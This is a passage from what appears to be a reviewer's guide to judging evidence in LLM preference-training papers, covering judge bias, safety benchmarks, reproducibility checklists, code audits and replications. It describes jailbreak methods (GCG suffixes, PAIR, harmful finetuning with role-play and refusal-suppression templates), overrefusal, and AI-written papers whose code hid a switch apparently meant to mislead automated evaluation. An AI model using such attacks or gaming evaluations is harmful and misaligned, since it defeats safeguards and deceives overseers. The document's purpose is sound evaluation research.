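The length-adjusted win rate may not always be the better measure. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) repeated each GPT-4 answer three times, and the win rate fell below 50%. Adding information apparently raises the judge's rating, while padding does not. If training makes a model's answers longer because they contain more of what users need, the adjustment may remove credit that the method deserves. But a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's raw win rate from 50%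 to 70% and Llama 3 70B's from 34% to 57%, without any training. A paper's claim of a six-point gain in raw win rate has to be judged against those increases. Hu and colleagues also found that DPO's gain over instruction tuning shrank when they compared answers of similar length.

### One table with two winners

The main results in the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues include a case where the better of two older methods depends on the column. CPO is a DPO variant that drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating the preferred answers. These are the scores on Mistral-Instruct:

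| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| CPO | 23.8 | 28.8 | 22.6 |
| SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 |

DPO beats CPO by 3.0 points on the length-controlled win rate but loses by 3.9 on the raw one, with the same answers and the same judge. The adjustment lowers CPO's score by 5 points and raises DPO's by about 2, as one would expect if CPO's answers were longer than GPT-4 Turbo's and DPO's were shorter. Each gap is less than two standard errors, so chance may have contributed to the reversal. CPO's 6.3-point lead on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts scored here without length adjustment, is harder to attribute to chance.

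Without misstating any result, a paper introducing CPO could have printed only the last two columns, and a paper defending DPO could have printed only the first. (AdaDPO's lead over DPO was likewise clearer on one win rate than on the other.) Because Meng and colleagues printed all three columns, readers can also see that CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard in this setting, although the abstract says SimPO outperforms existing approaches "consistently and significantly".

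### What "Style Outweighs Substance" found

By 2024, many post-training papers relied on model judges for nearly all their evidence. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 papers on post-training methods and datasets and records how each was evaluated in its main text. One of the eight papers from 2023 used only model judges, compared with seven of the ten from 2024, including the SimPO and KTO papers. If human comparisons are counted too, the papers that reported only preferences rose from three of eight to eight of ten. The list is not a random sample, because it covers papers that the researchers happened to use or cite. It also ignores appendices, which is where the SimPO paper, for example, reports its results on ordinary capability tests.

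Feuer and colleagues tested what judges reward by having four of them rate answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Across models, the overall verdict had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations can't show that judges ignore errors, because models that write well also tend to be right more often.

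Another experiment is more informative because the researchers altered all of their best model's answers in one respect and measured how much its Arena-Hard score fell.

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a false fact far less than a rude tone. The comparison isn't quite even, since the tone changed in every sentence while the error appeared in one place, and a very short answer may have lost useful content. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also a small model. Still, a method that made a model wrong more often could score almost as well on such a test.

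To look for this in practice, Feuer and colleagues then trained three instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B models further with DPO and tested them on Arena-Hard and on 19 benchmarks with known right answers.

| Instruction-tuning data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
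| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judged score at least doubled for two of the models, while world knowledge fell slightly in all three. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved only for the Magpie model. (An appendix gives 46.8 as the safety score for what looks like the same UltraChat model after DPO, which would make the small gain a loss.)

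The abstract makes the stronger claim that judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of alignment. The correlation between Arena-Hard and LiveBench, a benchmark with known answers, was 0.51 over eight models. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.9.

### Whether newer judges are more reliable

The judges in those experiments are now old. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested five newer ones on 4,000 user-voted Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine systems. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how closely each judge's ranking matched the users' ranking. It is 1 when two rankings order every pair alike and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each scored 0.89, reversing two of the 36 pairs of systems. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each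 scored 0.67, reversing six. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17, reversing 15. These figures measure agreement with the users' taste, so they don't show that Haiku's verdicts are more correct than Opus's.

Authors sometimes answer doubts about a judge by adding a second one. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs of systems where users had a clear favourite. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the users' favourite in 22 pairs and missed the same one, so the second judge added nothing. Luna gave a clear result on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Requiring agreement with Haiku removed most of Luna's errors but left a clear result on only eight pairs. Without the users' votes, no one could have known which of these situations applied.

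Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, seem to find the opposite, as three leading judges ranked 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. But those models ranged from raw pretrained ones, with average scores as low as 1.2 out of 10, to reasoning models that scored up to 7.8, and any competent judge can order such a range. The correlation fell to 0.72 on individual answers, and it was also lower for the better models. A DPO variant and DPO usually differ much less than most pairs in either study, so a judge's success in ranking a whole leaderboard is weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

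Judges can also agree because they miss the same problem. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, two judges gave 9.9 and 9.3 to a pitch for a for-profit school-tutoring company in China, and both missed the government's 2021 ban on such businesses. When the researchers made the judges recall relevant facts first, one lowered its score to 6.5 and the other still gave 9.9. Agreement between judges generally fell with this procedure. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement rested on surface polish. Part of the drop, however, must come from each judge now writing its own scoring guide. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that writing out criteria beforehand made a single judge more consistent across different pairs of answers to the same question.

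Even length bias isn't universal among judges. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of the four judges had it and one didn't. A reviewer shouldn't assume that a length correction developed for GPT-4 Turbo suits another judge.

### Safety claims

A paper on making models safer usually reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that these rates are often too noisy to compare. The usual datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use a subset, sometimes as few as 40, without explaining how they chose it. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

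Details of the setup can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to a harmful request. The attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time across reasonable choices of chat template, number format and text filter. The rate was 47% when they left out the system message, which contains standing instructions placed before a conversation. A defence could therefore appear to nearly halve the success rate if its authors tested it without a system message and copied the undefended model's score from a paper that used one.

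The judges are classifiers that label answers as harmful or not. On more than five million answers, two popular judges gave attack success rates that differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 for particular models. The choice of judge can favour a new defence, because training changes how a model writes and may produce answers unlike those the classifier was trained on. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 answers by hand, which takes little effort compared with training the defence.

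Researchers who propose a defence also choose which attacks to test it against. One model, R2D2, was trained to resist GCG and held up well against attacks with the same kind of target, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. Without the PAIR results, R2D2 would look much more robust. Safety scores can also mislead when a paper doesn't measure overrefusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests such as how to stab a balloon. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, yet Beyer and colleagues found that many defence papers report capability tests but not overrefusal.

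Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. With default settings, GCG needs about 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt, so many academic groups couldn't run it on larger datasets. Small datasets can be enough when the effect is large, and one team convincingly showed very high success rates with 50 prompts. No definition of harm will cover every case, so imperfect judges may be the best available. Image generation also advanced quickly even though people criticized its measures as biased. These are good reasons to accept a small test of a large effect, but they don't support a claim that one defence is five points better than another, or excuse a paper that doesn't explain how it picked its prompts. As a compromise, Beyer and colleagues suggest that each dataset include a small fixed subset for ablations and early experiments, with the full set still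 expected for headline claims.

### Finding what disappeared

A reviewer can start by listing every benchmark used in the two or three closest earlier papers. For a successor to SimPO, the list would include the two AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench (80 questions on which a judge rates answers from 1 to 10) and the capability tests in the appendix. If the new paper reports only some of these, the reviewer can ask whether the authors ran the others, what the scores were, and when they chose the main metric. An omission may have an innocent explanation, such as the developer withdrawing the judge model. Cost is rarely a good reason once the model has been trained. Feuer and colleagues estimate that judging six models on Arena-Hard cost them at most about $90.

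The reviewer next checks for the numbers needed to interpret the headline score. A paper that reports a win rate should also give the average answer length, and for AlpacaEval it should give both the raw and length-controlled win rates. If only the raw rate went up and answers grew by a third, the reviewer can ask for a comparison at matched lengths or with a baseline prompted to give more detail. The paper should also report how the starting model, the baseline and the new method score on a few tests with known answers, since a judge's verdict may not show a loss of knowledge. For a safety method, the same table should include overrefusal.

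Every row should also be scored with the same version of the judge. In Meng and colleagues' Mistral-Instruct results, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo lowered the MT-Bench scores by 1.0 to 1.4 points, while the ten models differed by at most 0.4 under either judge. If a team graded its own method with the older judge and copied DPO's score from a paper that used the newer one, it would report a gain several times larger than any real difference in the table. The ranking also changed, with SimPO first under GPT-4 Turbo but IPO and another method tied for first under GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues found that the ranking of five models was stable across three judges, but one model's win rate was 28.2% with one judge and 45.5% with another. In *Omni-Persona* (2026), too, a new judge changed the absolute scores more than the main ranking. Because "GPT-4 as judge" is too vague, a reviewer should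 look for the exact version and the judge's prompt, and ask the authors to rerun any rows they copied.

### When a narrow choice is fine

A paper can reasonably leave out some benchmarks. If it claims only to improve arithmetic, it can test arithmetic, provided it also checks that the training didn't damage much else. Feuer and colleagues want more benchmarks aimed at single qualities such as instruction following, and ask for general ones only when a paper makes broad claims. A paper can also drop a test if every method scores near the maximum or the answers have leaked into the training data, as long as it gives the reason and applies it to the baselines too. When the benchmarks don't support a claim, narrowing the claim is often easier than adding benchmarks. For example, a table may fully support "improves the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2" but not "improves alignment".

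Plans can also change for good reasons after some results are in. Han and Kim registered six judges but used five. They explain that they dropped the sixth because they didn't open another hosting account, and that they had already seen the results of the three Anthropic judges when they decided. They also state which hypotheses the change affected. They give the date of a second change, to their rule for majority votes, and note that it affects none of their hypothesis tests. An alignment method paper could disclose a change of benchmark in the same way in two or three sentences.

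## Reading the reproducibility checklist and the code

Conferences already ask authors to make some of these disclosures on a checklist submitted with the paper. Reviewers can use the checklist to see what the authors say they reported, and the code, if it is released, to see part of what they did.

### The questions on the form

Researchers first proposed a reproducibility checklist for machine learning at NeurIPS in late 2018. For the 2019 conference, every author had to fill it in at submission and again for the final version, answering yes, no or not applicable to each item. Pineau and colleagues reproduce the 2019 list, which covers the range of hyperparameters considered, how authors chose the best setting, the exact number of evaluation runs and clearly defined error bars.

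The form has grown since. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, list 15 questions for 2024, each of which needed a written justification as well as an answer. The 2025 form added a question about authors' use of language models. Four of its 16 questions bear directly on a results table:

| Question | Where to check the answer | A gap to look for |
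|---|---|---|
| 5. Code and data | The repository | Scripts for the new method but not for the baselines |
| 6. Training and test settings | The hyperparameter appendix | Final values with no account of how the authors chose them |
| 7. Error bars | The table behind the main claim | Error bars on a side result only, or over test questions only |
| 8. Compute | The runs that the paper reports | No mention of failed or preliminary experiments |

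Neither the 2019 nor the 2025 form has an item on ablations. The closest is a guideline under question 8 that authors should disclose whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs they left out. If a paper reports twelve runs of 18 GPU-hours each (216 in total) and its authors put the whole project at 2,000 GPU-hours, about nine-tenths of the compute went into runs that readers can't see. That is normal in research, but it gives a reviewer a good reason to ask how many of those runs went to the new method and how many to DPO.

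### Testing one answer against its table

In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) gave an unusually frank answer to question 7. Their method is for companies that let customers finetune a model on their own data. An attacker can add harmful examples to that data and then send the finetuned model harmful requests, disguised with a template the company didn't train against. MetaDefense trains the model to judge whether a request is harmful before answering, and whether its own partial answer is harmful while writing it.

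In the reproducibility checklist, the paper answers "No" to the question of whether it reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. The stated reasons are that its improvements over the baselines are large and that repeating language model experiments takes too much compute. The answer adds, "This procedure is standard in the LLM community."

This answer breaks no rule. NeurIPS tells authors that on code, "'No' is an acceptable answer", and that reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution. It also promises not to penalize honesty about limitations. It does warn that reviewers will take a dim view of a "No" to question 4, on whether the paper discloses enough for others to reproduce the main results, but the guidelines for question 7 contain no such warning. The reviewer's job is therefore to test the justification,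 starting with the claim that the improvements are large. These are attack success rates on Llama 2 7B, where lower is better:

| Attack template | Booster + LLaMA-Guard | Separate classifier | MetaDefense | MetaDefense, first check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 2.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Prefix injection | 22.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Role play | 27.3 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 |
| Refusal suppression | 29.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

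MetaDefense beats Booster with LLaMA-Guard, a combination of two earlier defences, by at least 20 points on each of the three disguised attacks. Each figure is an average over three models, each finetuned on a different harmless task, and the gap is at least 16 points on every task. The three models probably share one starting point, so they don't show how much a second full training run would differ. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large, so the justification holds for this comparison.

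The checklist's justification mentions only improvements over baselines, and it doesn't hold for the ablation. Removing the second check, on the partial answer, raises the attack success rate by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. Jiang and Pan write that using both checks "consistently outperforms either individual approach". If they simply switched off the second check at test time, a consistent direction is expected, because an extra filter can only block more answers. A reviewer who wants error bars should ask for them on the ablation.

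The same table also contradicts the paper's claim of lower attack success than all earlier kinds of defence, including those that act when the model answers. The separate classifier is one of those, and it has a lower rate than MetaDefense in all four rows above and in eight of twelve across the paper's three models. Jiang and Pan also describe MetaDefense as matching the classifier with half the memory. The memory saving is real, but MetaDefense's attack success rate is 7.2, compared with 0.9 for the classifier.

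Their argument about compute is also weak. The main training stage uses 10,000 examples, each later finetuning run uses 1,000, and the largest model has 7 billion parameters. They probably had enough compute to repeat at least the finetuning. They may well be right that single runs are standard, but a common practice can still mislead for the reasons given earlier.

A "Yes" also needs to be checked against its justification. Jiang and Pan answered "Yes" on open access to code because they promised to release it if the conference accepted the paper, so the code was not yet open at the time of review. The published abstract links to a repository. A team could also answer "Yes" on error bars because of a column like AlphaPO's, which covers only test prompts.

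### What the checklists have changed

The clearest change around the 2019 programme was in code release. In self-reports, the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) independently counted links, mostly to GitHub, and got 49.1% and 69.7%, so the rise was real, if slightly smaller than the self-reports suggest. But NeurIPS also introduced a policy that year of expecting, but not requiring, code for papers on new algorithms. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the checklist, the policy or a habit that was already spreading.

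The 2019 answers on error bars were less encouraging. Checklists for 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable, although only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject. Among reviewers, 34% found the checklist answers useful for evaluating the submission. Those reviewers gave higher scores, and the conference accepted more of the papers whose checklists they found useful. Pineau and colleagues state that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

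The largest set of checklist answers comes from language research. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed the checklists from 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Almost all authors (96%) said that they described their model clearly, and 70% said that they gave the hyperparameters of their best models. Only 51% said that they gave the ranges they had searched, 46% that they linked to code, and 39% that they stated how many settings they had tried. The lowest figure was the 37% who said that they reported summary statistics such as a mean, a variance or error bars. By their own account, authors were least likely to report what a reader needs to judge tuning budgets and chance variation.

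Conferences were more likely to accept submissions with more "Yes" answers on the checklist. Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of "Yes" answers, and a straight line accounted for 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. It would account for far less of the variation between individual papers, since grouping averages most of that away. The link needn't be causal. Careful teams may both report more and do better work, in which case ticking another box wouldn't help a weak paper. Submissions with "Yes" to every item fell below the trend, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked everything without checking.

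One exception was that authors who said they reported summary statistics had a below-average acceptance rate. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the field has not fully adopted the practice as a norm. Reviewers may also be less impressed by a gain once they can see how uncertain it is, but the data can't show that. If so, they are rewarding the omission that the checklist is supposed to discourage.

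Did the checklist make authors report more? Magnusson and colleagues compared the accepted papers in their data with 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had read by hand. Eight of ten items were more common after the checklist. But the later figures are authors' claims about themselves, while the earlier ones come from outside readers, so part of the increase may be optimism. Over the year that the four conferences span, the rates barely moved. Reviewers were kinder to this checklist than to the NeurIPS one: 17% called it very useful and 60% somewhat useful. (The NeurIPS survey also let reviewers answer that they hadn't read the checklist, which would lower its 34%.)

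### A language model that checks the answers

For NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues built an assistant that compared each checklist answer with the paper. Authors could use it before the deadline, and reviewers never saw its output. The assistant gave GPT-4 one question at a time, along with the authors' answer and justification, the official guidelines and the text of the paper, and GPT-4 returned comments and a score.

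Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant. In 78 responses to a survey afterwards, over 70% found it useful and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist. These authors had chosen both to try the tool and to answer the survey, so the figures probably overstate its usefulness. Of the 52 respondents who described problems, 20 mentioned inaccurate comments and 14 said the assistant was too strict. In 40 cases authors ran a paper through it twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. Goldberg and colleagues take this as a sign that some authors added content in response, but they don't claim that the assistant caused the changes.

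Longer justifications are not always better. In a separate test, the researchers had an AI rewrite the justifications on behalf of an imaginary dishonest author, and the assistant became significantly more lenient. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to check justifications against a paper.

Two of its other limits would matter for ablations. It read only the first 15,000 words of long papers, which could cut off the appendix where a missing row might be. It also ignored external links, so it never checked a repository. A current model would read more and make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but it would still only compare one text by the authors with another.

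### What a repository reveals about unreported runs

Reviewers often don't open the code. In the 2019 NeurIPS survey, reviewers noted in 5,298 responses that a submission came with code, but reported looking at it in only 2,255 and finding it useful in 1,315. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) describes 16 submissions with code that received 48 reviews in total. Two of the reviews mentioned the code, and only to express appreciation. That is a tiny sample from one corner of the field, but it is easy to see why reviewers skip the code, since reading an unfamiliar codebase can take longer than reading the paper.

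With language-model agents, such reading takes much less effort. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an agent called AuditOwl and ran it on 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from the NeurIPS 2025 main track. The agent compares each paper's claims with the code in its repository. Each finding then goes through a second, independent pass meant to refute it. For about half of the findings that survive, the agent also writes a small program that demonstrates the problem.

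The agent could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers. It reported 609 discrepancies in them, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as high or medium severity. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and what the code does, though it also found many technical bugs and some serious methodological errors. The agent traced results back to the code, and it found code that produces all of them for only 8% of papers.

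Eleven machine learning researchers then checked 120 of the findings, drawn from 30 papers. They judged two to be wrong and ten to be trivial. If the rest are similar, about 60 of the 609 findings are wrong or trivial, which is a good rate for an automatic reader. The check doesn't measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed.

The 8% figure shows that missing scripts are common. It doesn't show that the results in the other papers are wrong or that anyone hid something, and the papers cover all of machine learning, not just post-training. A reviewer who finds code for a paper's main method but none for its ablation table can fairly ask for the missing code.

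Code is more informative when it contains something the paper leaves out. *SciCoQA* (2026), a dataset of mismatches between papers and their code, has a category for important components that appear only in the code. A reviewer who finds such a component should add it to the list of expected ablation rows. *SciCoQA* also gives harmless causes for mismatches: one person may write the code and another the paper, authors simplify to keep the text readable, and late changes to the code don't always reach the manuscript.

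Configuration files, which store the settings for a run, can largely settle narrow questions. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes a paper that gives a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, while the released training scripts and 171 saved manifests all use $10^{-3}$. A reviewer can spot this mismatch without training anything. But the mismatch alone doesn't show which value produced the published table, or how much the results would change with the other one.

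In the fictional paper's repository, a reviewer might find traces like these:

| In the repository | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A configuration file called "no_filter" with no matching row | Somebody prepared that ablation | Whether the run ever started, finished or worked |
| A sweep script with 36 settings for the new method and a single setting for DPO | The tuning budgets were unequal | Whether the authors tuned DPO with another script |
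| A loop over ten seeds, in a paper that reports one run | Nine more results may exist | Whether the authors stopped after the first |
| An option that no script turns on | The authors tried or planned another component | Whether it came with somebody else's library |

An extreme case of a hidden option comes from AI-written papers. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit in which two papers by the ARC system presented a single algorithm, while the code contained several and chose between them by reading an undisclosed setting. One of the settings was named "ABLATION". The audit classed this as code that appears intended to mislead automated evaluation. The problem was that the paper didn't mention the alternatives. A switch named "ABLATION" is normal in honest research code, where it turns off a component for an ablation run.

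Reviewers can learn much less from a clean repository than from a messy one. Authors usually tidy their code before release, removing old sweep scripts for good reasons as well as bad ones. The released code may also not be what they ran. NeurIPS's 2019 policy, for example, explicitly accepted a reimplementation in place of the original. A script can also print the right table without running any experiments, by reading numbers that the authors saved earlier.

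### A checklist with one row per result

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, tried to connect the checklist to the code. Authors with papers accepted at STAI-X 2026 filled in one row for every experimental table and figure in the main text. Each row gives the command that produces the result, the expected output and running time, how closely a new run should match the reported result, and whether others can reproduce it fully, partly or not at all. An AI agent then tests the code against these statements, and a person decides which problems to raise with the authors.

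The agent checked 133 results from 36 papers. It failed to reproduce 85 of them, but in 68 of those cases it judged there was nothing to ask of the authors, for instance because the data were private or the full experiment would take too long. In three cases the code ran but the result still needed an explanation or a repair. After human review, the organizers raised 20 issues about ten papers with their authors. All 20 were eventually closed, although nobody fully reproduced some of the results involved.

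These numbers are a reason not to treat a failed run as a failed paper. Dong and colleagues also describe a mistake at ICML 2026, where the organizers of a reproduction effort claimed that a result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. The form Dong and colleagues use can still miss selective reporting, because it has one row for each result in the paper and therefore none for an ablation that the authors left out. It also doesn't cover appendix tables.

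### Records that authors can't edit

Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that better forms won't solve the problem. An author who invented every number could still answer "Yes" to every question, so in their words "the checklist verifies intention, not execution". They criticize most of the alternatives for the same reason. Conference volunteers who test submitted code can establish that it runs, but not that it produced the published numbers. Authors control their own experiment logs and choose what to share. A plan registered in advance doesn't tie the final numbers to a run.

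This argument is hard to dispute when applied to fraud, but it is less convincing as a case against checklists in general, because most problems in post-training papers can arise without anyone lying. Reviewers learned something true and useful from Jiang and Pan's "No", and they could act on it after verifying only the table. NeurIPS did find trust insufficient in a different setting. In 2026 it said that it could not rely on author declarations about AI use in position papers alone, and it began asking some authors for evidence of how they had written their papers.

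Keita and Homan propose that conferences require a signed record of each experiment, and they built a tool, K-Veritas, to produce it. The author types a short prefix before the usual training command. While the program runs, the tool records its printed output, takes fingerprints of the source files and samples processor, memory and GPU activity every second. At the end, it condenses the record into a single fingerprint and sends only that to an outside service for signing, so the training data stay on the author's machine. The author never holds the signing key. If anyone later changes even one digit of a result, the fingerprint no longer matches and the signature check fails.

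The run count is the most important feature for detecting selective reporting. The service registers every run under the tool when the run ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the final record includes the total number of runs and the number the authors kept. A reviewer who saw "40 runs, 1 kept" next to a six-point gain would know to ask about the other 39 runs.

But the count includes only runs made with the tool switched on, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. Suppose a team trains its method with ten seeds, finds that the seventh is best, and then repeats that run with the tool on. If training with the same seed gives nearly the same model each time, the record will correctly show one run, with one kept, but the result will still be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Registering plans in advance would reduce this problem, since the team would have to name its seeds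 before training. The tool also can't stop someone who tampers with the operating system, and signing the record of a badly designed experiment doesn't improve the experiment.

The extra work for authors seems small. Keita and Homan compare it to adding a logging library. Conferences would have to do much more, because somebody must store the records, protect and replace the signing keys, and audit the service. Many researchers would worry about a single service with the power to certify results, so Keita and Homan want several independent providers under a non-profit organization. They also want the records to inform reviewers' judgement, not replace it. They estimate that moving from voluntary use to a requirement would take 3 to 8 years. When they wrote, the public registry held 43 records.

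Companies might refuse to reveal details of their hardware or methods, so the proposal includes a minimal version with only the final scores, timestamps, software versions and seeds. A company could comply fully with this version without disclosing its run count, the number that would help most with selective reporting. Disclosing run counts also creates an incentive problem. The Tülu 3 team had good reasons for making thousands of runs and evaluations, but a rival that explored with the tool switched off would look more disciplined. Conferences would have to persuade reviewers not to penalize authors for disclosing a high count.

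*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes that authors publish the full record of each attempt an agent makes, with a list of what each reported score used and ignored. The paper examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI agents and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped attempts alongside the main score. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and crashes on 20, its score is 60% or 75% depending on whether the crashes count. Changing only the scoring rules on saved outputs from several benchmarks moved results by as much as 20.9 points. The proposed list would expose a convenient choice of scoring rule, but not a training run that the authors never evaluated in public.

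*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) goes further and proposes changing the order of review. The conference would use an AI system to run the submitted code and give reviewers a report that matches each claim to evidence and assesses whether the baselines were tested fairly. The paper illustrates this with a worked example, not a trial at a real conference. Rerunning every experiment would also take a great deal of compute, which the conference would have to obtain. And the conference could only run the code it received, so a filter ablation deleted before submission would still be missing.

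## Re-running the comparison: what replications of RLHF and DPO variants found

Reviewers can sometimes tell from a paper and its code that a run is missing, but someone has to train the models again to learn how it would have turned out. Several teams have done this for the best-known preference-training methods. Their results need the same checks as the original papers, because a replication can also use too few seeds or give one method bad settings.

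### PPO and DPO in 2024

Some of the first replications concerned PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 finding that RLHF produces better summaries of Reddit posts as models get larger. They trained models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds each. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a separate one for each stage, so the trend doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning.

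They also listed more than 20 implementation details, some of which could easily ruin a replication. For example, programmers often pad short examples with the same token that ends an answer. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop. OpenAI's paper and code also differed on the starting weights of the reward model's last layer, so someone working only from the paper would have built a different reward model. The paper gives the scale of these weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model, but the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is 45 times as large when $d$ is 2,048.

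Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why DPO was winning on academic benchmarks while companies used PPO for their best-known chatbots. Part of their explanation is a weakness in DPO's loss. Suppose a model starts out giving two answers equally often and never giving a third, and the only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, even if the model then gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90%. PPO can't produce that model, because its penalty for moving away from the starting model rules out answers the starting model never gives. The example shows only what the loss permits, not what usually happens in training, but in a small simulation DPO did raise the probability of one answer that was missing from the preference data from 0.11 to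 0.23.

Xu and colleagues also argue that earlier PPO runs were weak. They found that PPO needed normalized advantages, large batches and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the model being trained. With these, PPO beat DPO on every task they tried, from dialogue to competitive programming.

PPO and DPO differ in their training data as well as their losses. PPO trains on answers the current model has just written, while DPO normally trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues looked separately at the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts. According to a summary in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), they found PPO slightly ahead on several benchmarks and also got gains from larger reward models and synthetic preference data.

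### Seventeen algorithms on one budget

Spangher and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of their own. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 17 algorithms on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful and harmless answers. They gave every algorithm the same budget of three settings with three values each, or 27 combinations, and chose the settings after consulting the methods' inventors. The whole project took more than 3,500 training runs. These are some of the win rates against the starting model, with a 7-billion-parameter model as judge:

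| Algorithm | Summaries (%) | Helpful and harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68 | 58 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

Each win rate comes from 200 prompts, so two algorithms must differ by about 9 points to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, unless the researchers pair the results by prompt. By that threshold, the first five algorithms are tied on summaries. The abstract lists IPO among the "consistently top-performing" methods, but on the second task it did no better than the starting model.

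The judge was right only 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a model that truly won a share $p$ of comparisons would score $0.3 + 0.4p$. Every real gap would shrink to 40% of its size, and a model that truly won every comparison would score 70%. GRPO's 75% is above that limit, so either the score was partly luck or the judge's errors weren't random. Errors that favour one style of answer can make algorithms appear to differ when they don't.

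PPO's weak showing doesn't necessarily contradict Xu and colleagues, because the two papers tested DPO and PPO under different conditions. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training. This removes much of the mismatch between the data and the model's own answers, which Xu and colleagues blamed for DPO's problems. For PPO, Spangher and colleagues varied the learning rate, the penalty for leaving the starting model and the sampling temperature, but not the batch size.

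The equal budget is also hard to verify. For several algorithms the best learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, which isn't among the three values listed as searched. The listed grid would account for at most 1,458 runs, so more than 2,000 others went into repeats, failures or searches that the paper doesn't describe. (Even the number of algorithms varies, from sixteen in the introduction to eighteen in the table of win rates. The sixteen probably comes from *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, which looks like an earlier version of the work.)

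### Best settings and ordinary settings

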